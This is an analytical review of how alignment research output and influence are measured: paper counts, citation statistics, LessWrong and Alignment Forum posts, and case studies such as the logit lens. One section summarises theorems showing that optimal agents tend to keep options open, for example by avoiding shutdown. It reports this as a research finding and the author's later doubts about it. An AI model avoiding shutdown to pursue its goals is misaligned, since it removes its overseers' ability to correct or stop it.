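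The largest contributors of technical papers were two university centres, CHAI and FHI, and two labs, DeepMind and OpenAI. None of the nine independent groups was among them, although some worked mainly on governance or published little in a conventional format. MIRI had stopped publishing most of its research by default. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) did not require the researchers it supported to acknowledge its help, so the database records only part of the research it supported.

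Splitting credit equally among a closed list of organisations can produce strange results. *Concrete Problems* had an OpenAI author and acknowledged a grant from the Future of Life Institute. Both organisations were on the list, but Google Brain was not. Read literally, the rule would give half the paper to OpenAI, half to the institute that funded one of its authors, and nothing to Google Brain, where three of the authors worked. Riedel and Deibel may have recorded this paper differently, and they acknowledged that organisations rarely deserve equal credit, but they had no practical way to work out who deserved more. Their totals therefore come closer to measuring how much research each organisation supported than how much its staff wrote. That is what donors wanted to know, but it is less suited to comparing research settings.

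### How far the rule changes the totals

In the dataset of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the ranking of institutions depends on how papers are counted. Google DeepMind has an author on 107 of the papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, and the compilers say that industry labs dominate on this count. By lead institution, MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, comes first with 48 papers. The academic institute Mila has 46 and Google DeepMind 42. DeepMind's staff therefore led about two-fifths of the papers they worked on.

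The compilers used different standards for different kinds of organisation. They credited a company only if its authors led the paper, so DeepMind got no credit for a paper by university authors with one DeepMind co-author. They credited a training programme as the host even if it appeared only in the acknowledgements, and they were deliberately lax with other non-corporate organisations, so Mila got credit for some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored. They say the labs' shares would rise significantly if they treated the labs' secondary authors the same way. This difference in treatment could easily account for MATS's lead of six papers over DeepMind.

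These totals also cover 2019 to 2026. Filtering the public files by year would leave only 215 papers from 2019 to 2023. If a third of those had backing from a listed organisation or funder, as was true of papers before 2026 generally, there would be about 70 to divide among all the listed organisations and funders, and reclassifying a handful could change the ranking. The dataset is good evidence that lab staff often work on papers led by others, but it can't reliably show who led between 2016 and 2023.

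In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025, mostly by searching OpenAlex, a free research database, for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic and incomplete coverage of OpenAI, so they added research from those two companies' websites. They then used a keyword search, followed by a language model's check, to identify 1,178 of the papers as being about safety and reliability.

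The companies had 383 of these papers and the universities 795. Counted by author shares, the totals fall to 255 and 438. The drop is 33% for the companies and 45% for the universities, presumably because university authors more often wrote with people outside the eleven institutions. This narrows the universities' lead from just over two to one to about 1.7 to one. By author shares, the universities also lead per institution, with an average of 73 papers to the companies' 51. On the same measure, about one in six of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with safety or reliability, compared with one in eight at the universities.

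That is the clearest direct comparison of companies and universities in any of these datasets, but it is not quite a comparison of alignment research. Strauss and colleagues included bias, privacy, security and policy, and their figures run more than a year past 2023. Two of the five companies, Meta and Microsoft, are not among the labs compared here. Oxford, FHI's university, is missing, as is every independent group. They also required a term like "language model" in the title or abstract, which excludes much of the theory of agents and goals that CHAI and MIRI worked on in the earlier years.

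Strauss and colleagues' treatment of authors with two employers also favours the eleven institutions. They gave each author a single affiliation and chose one of the eleven whenever the author listed one, even if it wasn't listed first. A researcher who listed an independent non-profit first and Stanford second therefore counted entirely as Stanford. The rule doesn't settle how to count someone at both Berkeley and OpenAI, the kind of author who matters most in a comparison of universities with labs.

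In Strauss and colleagues' totals for all generative AI research, again by author shares, Google DeepMind had 969 papers, which was 63% of the companies' total and more than any university had. Carnegie Mellon had 878 and Stanford 828, while OpenAI had 64 and Anthropic 62. Totals for "the labs" in this dataset therefore mostly reflect Google's output. They combined Google's papers with DeepMind's for the whole period, including the years when Google Brain and DeepMind were separate groups.

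### Counting the labs alone

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* has a narrower subject and a period that fits better. It covers January 2022 to July 2024, and 24 of those 31 months fall before 2024. It counted a paper if Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI had published it on the company's website, or if the first author listed one of them as an affiliation. It treated Google Brain as separate from DeepMind until they merged in April 2023. The papers of a Brain researcher who published only preprints could therefore start to count that spring, even if the researcher's job and subject had not changed.

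The final total was 80 papers. An earlier version reported 61, nearly a quarter too few, because faulty code had excluded some relevant preprints. The authors published a correction in September 2024. They found the mistake in a study whose code and list of papers were public, and other counts may contain similar errors that nobody has found.

Of the 80 papers, 31 were on better ways of using human feedback in training, 19 on mechanistic interpretability (explaining a network's behaviour by its internal computations), 10 on robustness and 9 on tests for dangerous capabilities. The other 11 covered power-seeking, honesty, safety by design, making models forget dangerous knowledge, and deliberately building small examples of misaligned models. None were on the safety of several AI systems interacting, or on "control", which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. Each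 paper is counted in only one category, even if it covers two subjects.

The corrected list still had gaps. In the comments on *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a LessWrong post about the study, a reader familiar with the field reported that about half of Google DeepMind's output on mechanistic interpretability was missing. One of the study's authors replied that most of the missing papers had none of the searched keywords in their titles, and that the company's website didn't link to them. The team decided not to add them because correcting one company's list by hand would have made the comparison between companies less consistent. The decision was defensible, but it leaves DeepMind's total too low, and probably the 24% for interpretability too.

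The same exchange raised the question of what counts as a paper. The study had counted some of Anthropic's informal interpretability updates because Anthropic's website labelled them as papers. Google DeepMind may have used a stricter definition, but the author preferred to accept each company's own usage. This makes comparisons between the labs unreliable, since a company can raise its total by using the label more freely.

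Readers also disagreed about what the total of 80 papers implied. One thought it tiny compared with the number of preprints from outside the labs, and wouldn't have been surprised to find more than 90 outside papers on just one topic, making models forget dangerous knowledge, on which the labs had two. Another called counting papers a poor strategy, but also thought that research outside the labs looked competitive with research inside them and had probably produced more total progress on safety. Neither reader had counted the outside papers, and nobody has searched universities and independent groups using the study's criteria, so the labs' share of the research can't be calculated.

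Independent groups have the worst coverage. Riedel and Deibel included nine, but their data stop in 2020, before Redwood Research and ARC existed. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* and Strauss and colleagues included none. The conference dataset covers some later groups, but only their papers accepted at one of three selective conferences. There is no total for independent research between 2021 and 2023 comparable with those for labs or universities.

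### The apparent fall in 2020

Riedel and Deibel counted 73 technical papers from their 17 organisations in 2019 and 50 in 2020. The count fell at all four of the largest contributors, so if the decline was real, it affected both labs and universities. They were wary enough of the decline to put off analysing how individual organisations' output had changed over time.

The compilers thought late discovery might explain much of the fall. Organisations could not pass on papers that their researchers had not yet reported, and review articles can't mention papers written after them, so the latest year is affected most. To account for the whole fall, the compilers would have had to miss about a third of the year's papers, which is possible. The unfinished year explains little by itself, because the database came out in December 2020 and, at the previous year's rate, missing a whole month would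 have left out only about six papers.

Technical papers fell in number but papers on governance and strategy did not, and neither late discovery nor the pandemic explains the difference. Most of the fall was in conference papers, which suggests that conferences were disrupted, yet conference papers on governance and strategy increased. Technical research may have moved outside the 17 organisations or into blog posts. Technical papers from outside those organisations rose from 19 to 32, and blog posts also increased, but the compilers drew no conclusion because the data were patchy.

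The fall is more puzzling because their dating rule should have raised the figure for 2020. They dated a preprint by its first appearance, then changed the date when a journal or conference published it, so the latest year gained old work as well as new. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper on decision theory by Ben Levinstein and MIRI's Nate Soares, had been public since at least 2017 but counted towards 2020. Apart from some blog posts, all of MIRI's items for 2020 were old preprints of this kind, so they reflect when papers were published rather than what MIRI researched that year.

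A later database, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, doesn't settle the matter because it has the most gaps in its earliest years, 2020 and 2021, according to its author. Coverage of 2020 is therefore weak in both collections, since it is the newest year in one and the oldest in the other. The best check would be to repeat Riedel and Deibel's search now that the organisations' lists and the review articles have caught up, and to date each paper by its first appearance. If the gap between 73 and 50 closed, late discovery would have been the cause.

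## Measuring influence

After listing the papers, a compiler can measure their influence by how often other papers cite them, how often other researchers use their methods, whether companies build the work into the systems they release, and whether it changes what other researchers choose to study.

The 2017 paper in which Christiano and colleagues trained agents on people's choices between video clips could have all four kinds of influence. A student who mentions it in a literature review adds a citation, and one who trains an agent the same way uses its method. A company that releases a chatbot trained with a reward learned from people's choices has adopted it. If the paper leads another student to change thesis topics and study how learned rewards go wrong, it has changed what people research, even if the student criticizes it.

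Citations favour visible work and conventional papers on popular subjects, so a group that publishes as little as MIRI is at a disadvantage. Use by others favours methods that come with working code and run on a modest budget, so universities and independent groups have a better chance. Adoption in deployed systems favours labs almost by definition, because they own the systems. An idea from Berkeley reaches a product only if a company picks it up, which the company may never disclose. Influence on what others study favours people who write research agendas or supervise students. A small non-profit can do well on this measure with very few publications, but this kind of influence is the hardest of the four to observe.

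### Citations to company and university papers

In the generative AI research that Strauss and colleagues collected, company papers had 119,845 citations and university papers had 78,858, although universities published more than twice as many papers. The researchers allocated both papers and citations according to author shares.

| Institution | Citations | Mean per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 69,453 | 72 |
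| Stanford | 19,701 | 24 |
| OpenAI | 17,709 | 278 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 17,030 | 19 |
| University of Washington | 13,010 | 30 |
| Meta | 12,584 | 196 |
| MIT | 12,276 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 11,973 | 32 |
| Berkeley | 9,705 | 23 |
| Anthropic | 8,127 | 131 |
| New York University | 7,136 | 17 |

Google DeepMind accounted for 58% of the companies' citations. Without it, the other four companies have about 50,400, well behind the universities. Those four still lead per paper, with an average of about 90 citations compared with 22 for the universities. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together have about 95,300 citations, with a mean of 87 per paper.

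Anthropic had the most citations for safety and reliability research, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three were far ahead of every university in the dataset. Their lead came mainly from papers on alignment and on testing models, while universities had far more citations than companies for work on ethics and bias. A count restricted to alignment would probably show the labs further ahead.

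Strauss and colleagues also checked whether companies had simply worked on more popular topics. They used a logistic regression, a standard way of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to predict whether a paper was among the most cited 1%:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_{s_i} + \gamma_{g_i} + \delta_{s_i,g_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that paper $i$ is in the top 1%, $s_i$ is its safety classification, which covers eight topics, and $g_i$ indicates whether it came from a company or a university. The last term lets the companies' advantage vary by topic. The estimated probability was at most 1–2% for university papers and reached around 9% for company papers.

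Strauss and colleagues describe the increase from 2% to 9% as a 4.5-fold increase in the odds, but 4.5 is the ratio of the probabilities. The odds rise by a factor of about 4.8. If the top 1% refers to the whole dataset, the 9% also can't apply to the average company paper. The companies had 2,157 of the dataset's 9,439 papers, so even if they had written every paper in the top 1%, only 4.4% of their papers would have been in it. The 9% must come from the topics where the companies did best.

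The regression adjusts for topic, type of institution and the interaction between the two. It leaves out the year of publication, the number of authors, the computing power used, the authors' earlier reputations and whether the paper introduced a model others could use. Any of these could account for part of the gap.

Publication year is the easiest factor to correct for. A paper from early 2020 had five years to collect citations, while one from March 2025 had almost no time. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) counted only the citations that a paper received in its year of publication and the next three. Its conclusions did not depend on this choice, but it compared companies only with each other. The same rule would give alignment papers from 2016 to 2023 roughly equal time to collect citations, although the count for the 2023 papers will not be complete until the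 end of 2026.

### One missing paper

The citation data also lack InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Strauss and colleagues disclosed the gap in a footnote. Their dataset had an earlier version of the work without a citation count, and they replaced missing values with zeros in the regression, so one of the most cited papers from any company was presumably counted as having no citations.

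Restoring the InstructGPT paper would increase the companies' lead over the universities and change the order of the labs. InstructGPT had more citations than Anthropic's papers on all subjects combined (8,127), so OpenAI would overtake Anthropic in safety research. OpenAI's mean citation count for all generative AI papers would also rise from 278 to about 480.

A mean is vulnerable to a single paper in a way that a median, the middle value, isn't. Suppose that a lab and a university group publish five papers each:

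| | Citations | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group | 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Lab, without a famous paper | 5, 8, 10, 12, 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Lab, with a famous paper | 5, 8, 10, 12, 965 | 200 | 10 |

The university group has the higher mean and median until the lab's best paper becomes famous. The lab's mean then rises to 200, far above the university group's, but the lab's median stays at 10.

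The best measure depends on the question. The median describes the typical paper, so it is the better guide to whether a researcher's work would find more readers at a lab. But it does not reflect how heavily the most famous papers were cited, and those papers matter most if a few papers did most to change alignment research. A comparison should give the total, the median and the share of citations that went to the top one or two papers. Strauss and colleagues published totals and means, which show that company papers received more attention overall, but not whether the typical company paper did.

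### Citations and the quality of an idea

Researchers often cite a paper for reasons other than admiration for its ideas. Researchers who experiment on a company's model usually cite the paper that introduced it, even if their experiment has nothing to do with the paper's method. A famous product also brings the paper more readers, some of whom cite it as the standard example of its kind. A university group with an equally good idea but no product gets none of these citations.

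One way to estimate the size of this effect is to draw a random sample of, say, 100 citations to each paper and sort them by whether the citing work used the paper's model, built on its method, tested its claims or only mentioned it. This takes a few days per paper, so it is more practical for comparing twenty influential papers than a thousand.

Company funding is also associated with high citation counts. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) classified papers at ten leading AI conferences by their acknowledged funders, so a university paper with a Google grant counts as industry-funded. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. The standard for "highly cited" was based on the h5-index, a citation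 score for conferences and journals. Company money may have paid for better experiments, or companies may have picked researchers who were already doing well.

Gnewuch and Ruas also found that industry-funded papers increasingly cited other industry-funded papers and tended to cite recent work. If the same is true of alignment research, a lab's citation count depends partly on how many papers other labs published. It would help to count how often universities and independent groups cite labs, and how often labs cite them.

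### Adoption and the spread of ideas

Cottier and colleagues measured adoption directly. They took a list of innovations from a survey of language models, traced each one to the earliest paper that introduced it, and checked whether the ten largest publicly documented language models as of June 2023 used it. Google's innovations, excluding DeepMind's, were used most often. OpenAI's were used about a third as often and included instruction tuning, which the researchers traced to the InstructGPT paper. Meta's and DeepMind's came next.

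Few of these innovations were about alignment, and the tally credits only companies, so it can't be used to compare settings. But a compiler could easily adapt the procedure by listing alignment methods, tracing their origins and checking the published descriptions of each year's leading models. It would be harder to decide whom to credit when a university group invents a method and a lab makes it work on large models. The result would depend on whether the compiler traces the method to its earliest paper, which favours the university, or to the version in use, which favours the lab. The approach also misses any model whose developer keeps its methods secret.

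Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, came closer to measuring what researchers choose to write about. They followed phrases in the abstracts of AI papers and asked how often a phrase passed from a paper to those that cited it. Their score for a phrase $m$, which they took from earlier work, is

$$M_m = f_m \times \frac{\text{sticking factor}}{\text{sparking factor}}$$

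The term $f_m$ is the phrase's relative frequency. The sticking factor is the share of papers using the phrase among those that cite at least one paper that uses it. The sparking factor is the same share among papers that cite no such paper.

In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 papers, 200 cite a paper with "reward hacking" in its abstract, and 50 of those 200 use the phrase themselves, which gives a sticking factor of 0.25. Of the other 9,800, 49 use it, which gives a sparking factor of 0.005. Papers that cite a paper using the phrase are therefore 50 times as likely to use it as papers that don't. Multiplying this ratio by the phrase's frequency, 99 in 10,000, gives a score of about 0.5 and stops very rare phrases from dominating.

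To compare settings, Giziński and colleagues recalculated the sticking factor for papers that cited work from a particular kind of institution. The most contagious phrases were divided about equally among large technology companies, universities and collaborations between the two. The most cited papers were collaborations. So in AI as a whole, the companies had an advantage in citations but no clear advantage in spreading ideas.

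Searching for phrases is an imperfect way to trace ideas. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, was partly a response to the worry that a trained model might contain a "mesa-optimiser", a process pursuing goals of its own. The accompanying Alignment Forum post explained the connection. But the paper never uses the word "mesa", perhaps because of its reviewers, so a search of abstracts for the term would miss this influence. Such searches probably undercount the influence of independent researchers most, since academics may avoid vocabulary that started on a forum.

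### The influence of an agenda

A research agenda needs different evidence, because its purpose is to get other people working on a problem. Citations from within alignment research are more informative than total citations. Riedel said of the database he and Deibel compiled that, to judge whether a paper was notable, he would have needed to know how often papers on the safety of transformative AI cited it. In a ranking by total citations, borderline subjects such as interpretability could dominate because they had larger audiences. The remedy is to count only citations from a fixed list of alignment papers, but any bias in the list then affects the result. For example, a list that covers safety organisations best will make the agendas they favour look the most influential.

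Papers that test an agenda's claims are stronger evidence of its influence than papers that cite it in passing, because they add to what is known about it. Citation counts weigh both equally. One proposal for supervising advanced AI is to have two systems debate a question in front of a human judge. Kovařík and Carey, in a 2019 paper from FHI, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed this proposal mathematically. They showed that, for one class of debates, stopping even one step short of setting out the whole answer could leave the judge arbitrarily far from the truth. They also identified narrower classes in which debate did much better.

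The people who took up an agenda are the third kind of evidence. A compiler can list them, note where they were before and check whether they were still working on the agenda two or three years later. Funding alone is a poor substitute for these records. Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship paid for doctoral students interested in the long-term effects of AI. A reviewer who looked up the 2018 and 2019 fellows found that more than half had no publications relevant to AI safety from 2019 to 2021, and that only two had co-written a paper he considered highly relevant. Counting every fellow as a recruit to alignment would therefore have been a serious mistake, though these findings don't make the fellowship a failure, since the foundation had not meant it to be specific to safety.

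### Expert judgements

That reviewer, a donor with a background in institutional investment, wrote a long review of the field each year from 2016 to 2021. He read many papers, summarised a large share of them and gave his opinion of each organisation's output. In the 2021 edition, he concluded that companies were doing an increasing amount of the best work, and named DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. His judgement bears directly on the comparison because he also read the independent and academic work closely.

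It is still one person's opinion. He described himself as a non-expert, had not generally checked the proofs, and had conflicts of interest he could not disclose individually. His 2020 and 2021 reviews also left out infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how agents can learn about a world too complex for them to model. MIRI had named it as some of its most interesting public work of 2020. When a reader asked about the omission, he said he might add it later.

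He had also found that people he respected disagreed about which papers were good. Several times they admired work he thought pointless, or persuaded him that work he had admired was bad. In 2021 he asked organisations which other organisation they would most like to see funded. The clear winner was the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, so the result didn't help to compare research groups. He also warned that the question favoured well-known names.

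A survey could measure influence better by asking researchers from AI labs, universities and independent research to compare pairs of papers without the authors' names, some years after publication. It should report how often the judges agreed, because an average conceals disagreement. Any alignment researcher would recognise InstructGPT or *Concrete Problems* even without the names, so the judges should also say whether they already knew each paper. If the labs' advantage shrank among papers the judges had never seen, reputation would be the likely reason.

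## Posts on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong

Many researchers published alignment work only as posts on LessWrong or the linked Alignment Forum, so counts of papers and citations miss it. LessWrong is a public discussion site about reasoning, philosophy and AI. Its developers launched the Alignment Forum on 29 October 2018 as a more selective site for technical work, replacing the smaller Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) lists helping newcomers start alignment research among the site's main goals. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, the founders said that twenty years earlier they might have started a journal or a conference, but that a website could provide faster and more comprehensive peer review.

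### Who may post and who checks the work

Members can post whatever they like on the Alignment Forum, and the software copies each post to LessWrong. In 2021 there were between 50 and 100 members, according to the forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*. Working on alignment professionally was not enough to qualify for membership. Everyone else could post on LessWrong, and a member or administrator could promote the post to the forum. From August 2021 non-members could also submit work directly for an administrator to accept or reject.

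Readers vote and comment on a post after it is published. The two sites keep separate scores, as *Welcome and FAQ* explains, so a post can be popular on LessWrong and score poorly among Alignment Forum members. The FAQ describes this rating by many readers as a form of peer review. A journal editor, by contrast, asks a few specialists to read a manuscript before publication, and the author has to answer their objections. On the forum, nobody has to read a post, voters don't have to give reasons, and the author can ignore criticism. But everyone can read the comments, while most journals keep referees' reports private.

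*An Alignment Journal* (2026), a plan for a new peer-reviewed journal, argued that all but the most popular forum posts often lack deep expert review. It also described reviewers at machine-learning conferences as rushed and weakly motivated.

The Alignment Forum's membership rules caused a dispute in 2021. Peter Hase, a doctoral student working on interpretability, had applied three times without a reply. He then wrote a long review of interpretability research with a member, Owen Shen, and found he couldn't answer comments on his own post. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, he said it had been easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference. An administrator apologised, blamed a software bug for the blocked replies, and compared membership to a seat on a conference committee, because members can promote other people's work. Before the forum's launch, nearly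 all the researchers its team consulted had said they wouldn't take part in an open forum.

The administrator also admitted that the moderators might be worse at judging interpretability work than theory. Interpretability researchers could publish in computer science journals more easily than theorists could, so the moderators had seen less of their work. If so, the forum's preference for theory partly reflects what its moderators knew, and a count of its posts will understate experimental work by newcomers.

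### The yearly review

Most posts get nearly all their attention in the first few days. To correct for this, LessWrong has held a yearly review since late 2019, in which users reassess posts that are at least a year old. According to LessWrong, users first nominate posts for two weeks, and any post with two preliminary votes goes forward. Users then spend four weeks writing reviews, and posts with at least one review go to a final two-week vote.

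Voters have a limited number of points, and strong votes cost disproportionately more. In the examples that a reader gave under *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, a vote of strength 1 costs 1 point, strength 4 costs 10 and strength 9 costs 45. These fit the formula

$$c(v) = \frac{v(v+1)}{2}$$

where $v$ is the strength of the vote and $c(v)$ its cost. Someone with 45 points could cast one vote of strength 9 or four of strength 4, with 5 points left over. The rule lets people show how strongly they feel about a post but makes it expensive to spend everything on a favourite.

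In LessWrong's first review, 59 of 430 eligible voters took part (Pace, *2018 Review*), and 39 users wrote 120 reviews of 75 posts. That is 1.6 reviews per post, compared with 2.5 per paper in a trial at a 2025 conference, where the organisers offered to pay reviewers (*An Alignment Journal*). Later reviews had more candidates, with users nominating 291 posts from 2021 and 339 from 2022 (RobertM, 2023, *The LessWrong 2022 Review*).

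Voters in LessWrong's yearly review can consider whether an idea turned out to be useful, as in a conference's "test of time" award, whereas journal referees judge a paper before anyone has tried to use it. But the voters are self-selected and may know the authors. The organisers hid authors' names in the first review but later mostly stopped, partly because readers recognise the posts anyway. The review also covers everything on LessWrong, so technical results compete for votes with essays on how to think clearly.

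In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, Shimi, Collman and Perret reviewed several posts to find out what peer review for alignment might look like. In January 2023, *Review AI Alignment posts* reported that many people in the field wished for a better review process. Its author, one of LessWrong's developers, had hesitated to create an official one because alignment researchers disagreed about what good work looked like. In the comments, one researcher said that the work he favoured was usually in papers and that he sent his criticism to the authors privately. He said that making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work. Experts may therefore have read a post or paper even if it drew no public criticism.

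### What is on the forum and what is on arXiv

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough attempt to measure both forum posts and papers. Its dataset contains 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, about three times the 707 alignment papers it includes from the preprint server arXiv, along with books, blogs, newsletters and transcripts.

To find out what these texts were about, they used a language model called SPECTER, which turns a title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. Many posts have no abstract, so Kirchner and colleagues used the first two to five paragraphs instead. They then sorted the texts with k-means clustering, which places a chosen number of centres among the points, assigns each text to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts and repeats until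 the groups settle. They chose five groups and named them after looking at the most prolific authors and the commonest words:

| Group | Texts | Where authors tended to publish | Most prolific author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Alignment Forum | Stuart Armstrong (154) |
| Value alignment | 670 | Alignment Forum | Stuart Armstrong (54) |
| Tool alignment (mainly language models) | 593 | arXiv | Jacob Steinhardt (20) |
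| Agent alignment (mainly reinforcement learning) | 567 | arXiv | Sergey Levine (55) |
| AI governance | 383 | Alignment Forum | Daniel Kokotajlo (21) |

Theory was mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. The split is probably real, since it matches what each site's authors worked on, but the method may exaggerate it. The opening paragraphs of a post are written differently from an abstract, and SPECTER's embeddings could reflect that difference as well as the subject. Kirchner and colleagues also acknowledged that choosing five groups was partly subjective.

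A few people wrote much of the theory. The five most prolific authors in alignment foundations had 444 texts between them, equal to 45% of the group if they wrote none together. In tool alignment, the top five had 75, or 13%. Kirchner and colleagues measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient,

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

where $x_i$ is the number of texts by researcher $i$, $n$ is the number of researchers and $\bar{x}$ is the average per researcher. It is 0 if everyone writes the same amount and approaches 1 if one person writes everything. Four researchers with 1, 1, 1 and 9 texts have a coefficient of 0.5. Alignment foundations had the highest coefficient of the five groups.

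Armstrong was at Oxford's FHI, while Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who came next in alignment foundations with 95 and 94 texts, were at MIRI. Including posts would therefore raise the total for academia as well as for independent groups. Treating the forum as independent and arXiv as academic would misclassify Armstrong's posts.

### The apparent fall after 2019

In the first version of this dataset, the number of arXiv papers dropped sharply after 2019 while the number of forum posts kept rising. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had missed recent papers, because they had started from Riedel and Deibel's database as it stood in 2020 and added later papers cautiously, by hand. The drop may therefore not mean that alignment researchers were abandoning papers for posts.

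Researchers trained a logistic regression classifier on SPECTER embeddings to distinguish alignment papers from other papers. The positive examples were 707 alignment papers, and the negative examples were 1,679 other papers that these cited. On papers held back from training, the classifier's AUC was 0.75, which means that it would score a randomly chosen alignment paper higher than a randomly chosen cited paper three times out of four. Guessing would give 0.5. The test was fairly hard because papers that alignment researchers cite tend to resemble alignment papers.

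Kirchner and colleagues then scored every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept those that scored above 75%. With the 4,621 papers this added, the number of arXiv papers no longer fell but rose about as fast as the number of forum posts.

The missing papers explain the fall better than a retreat from publishing does, but the new total is much less certain than the old one. As with ETO's classifier, false positives make up a larger share of the results when relevant papers are rare. In a hypothetical set of 50,000 papers, 1,000 of them about alignment, a classifier that accepted half of the alignment papers and 5% of the rest would return 500 alignment papers and 2,450 others. The real error rate at the 75% cut-off could be lower. The additions change a three-to-one majority for the forum into a majority of about five to two for arXiv, so it would be worth checking a random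 sample of the 4,621 before relying on either ratio.

### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

The logit lens is an idea that passed from a post into the formal literature. A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-2 processes text in a series of layers. At each position in the text, the model holds a long list of numbers that every layer adjusts. After the last layer, the model converts the list into logits, which are scores for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next.

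In August 2020, a pseudonymous writer called nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT: the logit lens* on LessWrong. The post asked what would happen if one applied that final conversion early, to the output of a middle layer. If $h_\ell$ is the list of numbers after layer $\ell$, the method computes

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the result into scores. The method needs no training and only a few lines of code. In GPT-2, the middle layers often gave plausible guesses at the next token, and later layers refined them. The post suggested that the model forms a rough prediction early and then improves it.

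Other researchers took up the logit lens, but it worked badly on some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) identified two faults. The lens was unreliable, since on models such as BLOOM its top prediction was often the token the model had just read. It was also biased, consistently giving some tokens more or less probability than the model's final output did. The logit lens treats every layer as if it used the last layer's format, but different layers can represent the same information differently.

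Belrose and colleagues repaired this by learning a small translation for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" left the model unchanged and adjusted only the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens and with less bias. The paper also checked that features which mattered to the lens mattered to the model itself.

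"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" came two and a half years after nostalgebraist's post on the logit lens. It added systematic tests on many models, a diagnosis of the method's failures and a correction. It built directly on the post and credited it by name. Counting only papers would leave out nostalgebraist and divide the credit among the people who wrote this one, including Steinhardt at Berkeley and researchers at the independent group EleutherAI.

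### A post that its author stopped relying on

In late 2019, Alex Turner published *Seeking Power is Often Robustly Instrumental in MDPs*, a post about theorems on agents in Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step choice. The theorems showed that, in certain environments, the best strategy for most possible goals keeps options open, for example by avoiding shutdown. Many readers took this as support for the fear that advanced AI would seek power. Turner rewrote the post for LessWrong's review of 2019, and LessWrong dates the announcement of the new version to 23 December 2020. A related paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2021.

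Turner later came to think that the theorems had little bearing on real systems. They describe optimal strategies, and training a neural network does not usually find one. His 2022 post *Reward is not the optimization target* argued that training a system with rewards doesn't necessarily make it pursue reward. The post was among the twenty with the most nomination votes in that year's review.

The yearly review led to a rewrite that explained the results better, but neither the review nor the conference's referees settled whether the results applied to real AI. The proofs were sound and needed no retraction. The rewrite also makes the post's influence harder to trace, because a paper that cited the post in mid-2020 was citing a different text from the one now online.

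### The case for posts and the case against

The strongest reason to include posts is that some useful work would otherwise go unrecorded. When adamShimi (2021) asked in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* which posts deserved peer review, the user johnswentworth answered that much of the writing on both sites is exploratory, and that researchers have to be willing to discuss incomplete ideas. Waiting for a publishable result could have delayed the logit lens by years. Posts also suit negative results, such as a failed proof or an experiment that found nothing, because researchers have little incentive to write papers about them. In their announcement, *The Alignment Journal* (2026), the journal's founders specifically asked for refutations and failed formalisations because they wanted more of them.

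The main objection to these posts is that they lack rigour. Readers may not be able to tell a tentative idea from a tested one, and others may build on an idea before anyone checks it. *Please Critique Things for the Review!* argues in response that LessWrong needs both brainstorming and pruning, and that the yearly review is the place for pruning. This works for posts that someone nominates and reviews, but the large majority get only the criticism readers offered when they were posted.

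Posts may also neglect earlier research, since no referee insists on citations, and this can make old ideas look new. Academics may hesitate to cite a website, which can leave new ideas in posts without credit. However, Hase and Shen's post summarised 70 papers, and Belrose and colleagues cited a pseudonymous post. Two examples don't show what is typical, and counting the references in a random sample of posts would be more informative.

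Hase also didn't want his review to appear only on LessWrong, because academics would think the site was about rationality. He said that candidates for university jobs still avoided mentioning long-term AI safety in their talks. The administrator replied that most academic discussion happens in private, whereas anyone can read the forum. Both points are fair, but outsiders may not read the forum just because they can, and Kirchner and colleagues' data can't show how many did.

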